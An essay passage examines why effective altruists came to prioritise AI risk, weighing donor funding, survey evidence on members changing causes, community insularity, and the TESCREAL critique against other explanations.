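In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to AI safety and related causes through the FTX Future Fund, which closed that year when his company went bankrupt. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) described the community as "still going strong" afterwards. That suggests it didn't depend on any one donor's money, but Open Philanthropy was still paying for much of the same work, and nobody knows what would happen if that funding stopped.

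In his 2022 history of the movement for Vox, Matthews worried about how much of its future depended on a few very rich donors. He also thought it had changed a great deal since 2013, whereas Gleiberman argues that its core had been much the same from the beginning. Both accounts could be accurate, because someone who came in through global poverty, as Matthews did, would have experienced the interest in AI as new even if the founders had shared it for years.

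### Who changed their minds, and who stayed

A survey can find more support for prioritizing AI risk among longer-standing members because people changed their minds or because those who disagreed left. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 cause prioritization* reports that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% toward the long-term future or catastrophic and existential risks. About 23% of all respondents had therefore moved toward those causes, so departures can't be the whole explanation. But the survey did not reach people who had left the movement, so it can't show how many left.

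Persuasion and departures can also add up to more than either would achieve alone. Take a group of 80 people who prefer poverty and 20 who prefer AI:

| What happens | Prefer poverty | Prefer AI | Share who prefer AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people switch to AI and nobody leaves | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Nobody switches, and half of those who prefer poverty leave | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 20 people switch, then half of those who still prefer poverty leave | 30 | 40 | 57% |

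AI gets a majority only when both happen. As the group changes, it will probably also attract different newcomers. Of the members surveyed, 31.5% thought they probably wouldn't have joined if the movement had backed other causes.

The 2019 figures don't show why people switched. They may have found the arguments convincing or adopted the opinions of friends and colleagues. Ahmed and colleagues describe a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the movement's forums and takes a job building language models in order to reduce the risks. In their account, the community sustains itself through forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. These can reinforce one another. A forecast that AGI is close makes the career advice more urgent, and people who follow that advice write papers that the next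 students read.

Their study mostly concerns a field that had already grown, so it better explains how concern about AI sustained itself than how it began. It also doesn't show that the students reasoned badly, since people learn most subjects from books, classmates and employers. The danger is that they may rarely meet a well-informed person who disagrees. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which let them escape academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Karnofsky raised the same worry in 2016, writing that he might be in an echo chamber.

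Leaders seem to have shifted their priorities before most other members. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told Taillandier and colleagues that there was "a little bit of a disconnect" between leaders and other members, because the leaders had become more interested in existential risks. Frustration with research on global health may also have made some members more willing to consider other causes. One interviewee complained that randomised trials in that field were expensive and laborious, and could then show barely any difference between people who got help and people who didn't. "I just think people have gotten tired of that level of rigour, frankly," the interviewee said. Any connection to the interest in AI is a guess, because the interviewee was not explaining that interest.

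### The argument about ideology

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, trace the interest in AGI to much older ideas. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as a bundle of overlapping ideologies. According to DAIR's summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue in their 2024 paper that much of the drive to build AGI is rooted in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They also argue that people building AGI use the language of safety and benefiting humanity to evade accountability.

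If they are right about the bundle, many of the effective altruists who took up AI risk should have come from the older groups. Some did, including Pablo Stafforini, who founded the Argentine chapter of Bostrom's World Transhumanist Association in 2003 and later worked as MacAskill's research assistant. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute told Taillandier and colleagues that effective altruism was "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense".

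Karnofsky doesn't fit this pattern. He came from finance, spent years recommending health charities, and doubted that an enormous future population would be worth vastly more than the present one. It is also unclear how well the pattern fits the many members who joined to fight poverty and later changed their minds.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, objects that Torres treats everyone who believes one of the label's seven ideas as believing them all, when effective altruists often worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might drive humanity extinct in 30 years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry more about climate change. Brennan does accept that the label can help outsiders see what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. For example, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor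 Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon get very strange.

This is a good answer to the claim that only an ideologue could worry about AI. It doesn't fully answer the historical claim, because the people around you affect which facts you find plausible. But intellectual ancestry doesn't explain well why AI risk gained priority when it did, since the movement had the same ancestors in 2009, when Giving What We Can asked its members to fight poverty, as in 2015.

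*Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on both 2024 papers and calls the AI safety community "dynamic, yet insular". It also criticizes AI companies for designing their own safety frameworks without democratic deliberation or consultation with affected communities. That criticism does not depend on Gebru and Torres's claims about eugenics.

### A comparison with other causes

Other causes provide a rough check on these explanations. Famous scientists have urged action on climate change and nuclear weapons for decades, yet Rethink Priorities found that members' ratings of both causes had fallen to their lowest levels by 2024, so endorsements are not enough to make effective altruists favour a cause. Animal welfare rose steadily without support comparable to Musk's or a technical breakthrough like AlphaGo, so a cause can rise without either.

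Open Philanthropy's choices match the members' ratings better. In 2018 it was making grants for AI risk, biosecurity and animal welfare. Members rated AI risk and biosecurity near the top in 2022, and their ratings of animal welfare had risen steadily by 2024. The grants may have drawn members toward these causes. But Open Philanthropy and the members also used the same tests, including how little money a cause already had. Climate change does badly on that test because it already has a lot of money, so the funder and the members could have reached similar conclusions separately.

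Each explanation works best for a different part of the change. The founders' early interest made AI an option within the movement from the start. The endorsements of 2014 and 2015 best fit the timing of its sudden prominence at the conference, especially since they gave people who already worried about AI a reason to speak up. Open Philanthropy then enabled many more members to work on AI for a living, and rapid progress persuaded some of the remaining sceptics in the 2020s. The arguments mattered throughout, because members still needed a reason to put AI before malaria, and neither grants nor famous supporters provided one. But nobody followed the same members from 2012 onward and recorded what changed their minds, so the weight of each cause is a matter of judgement.
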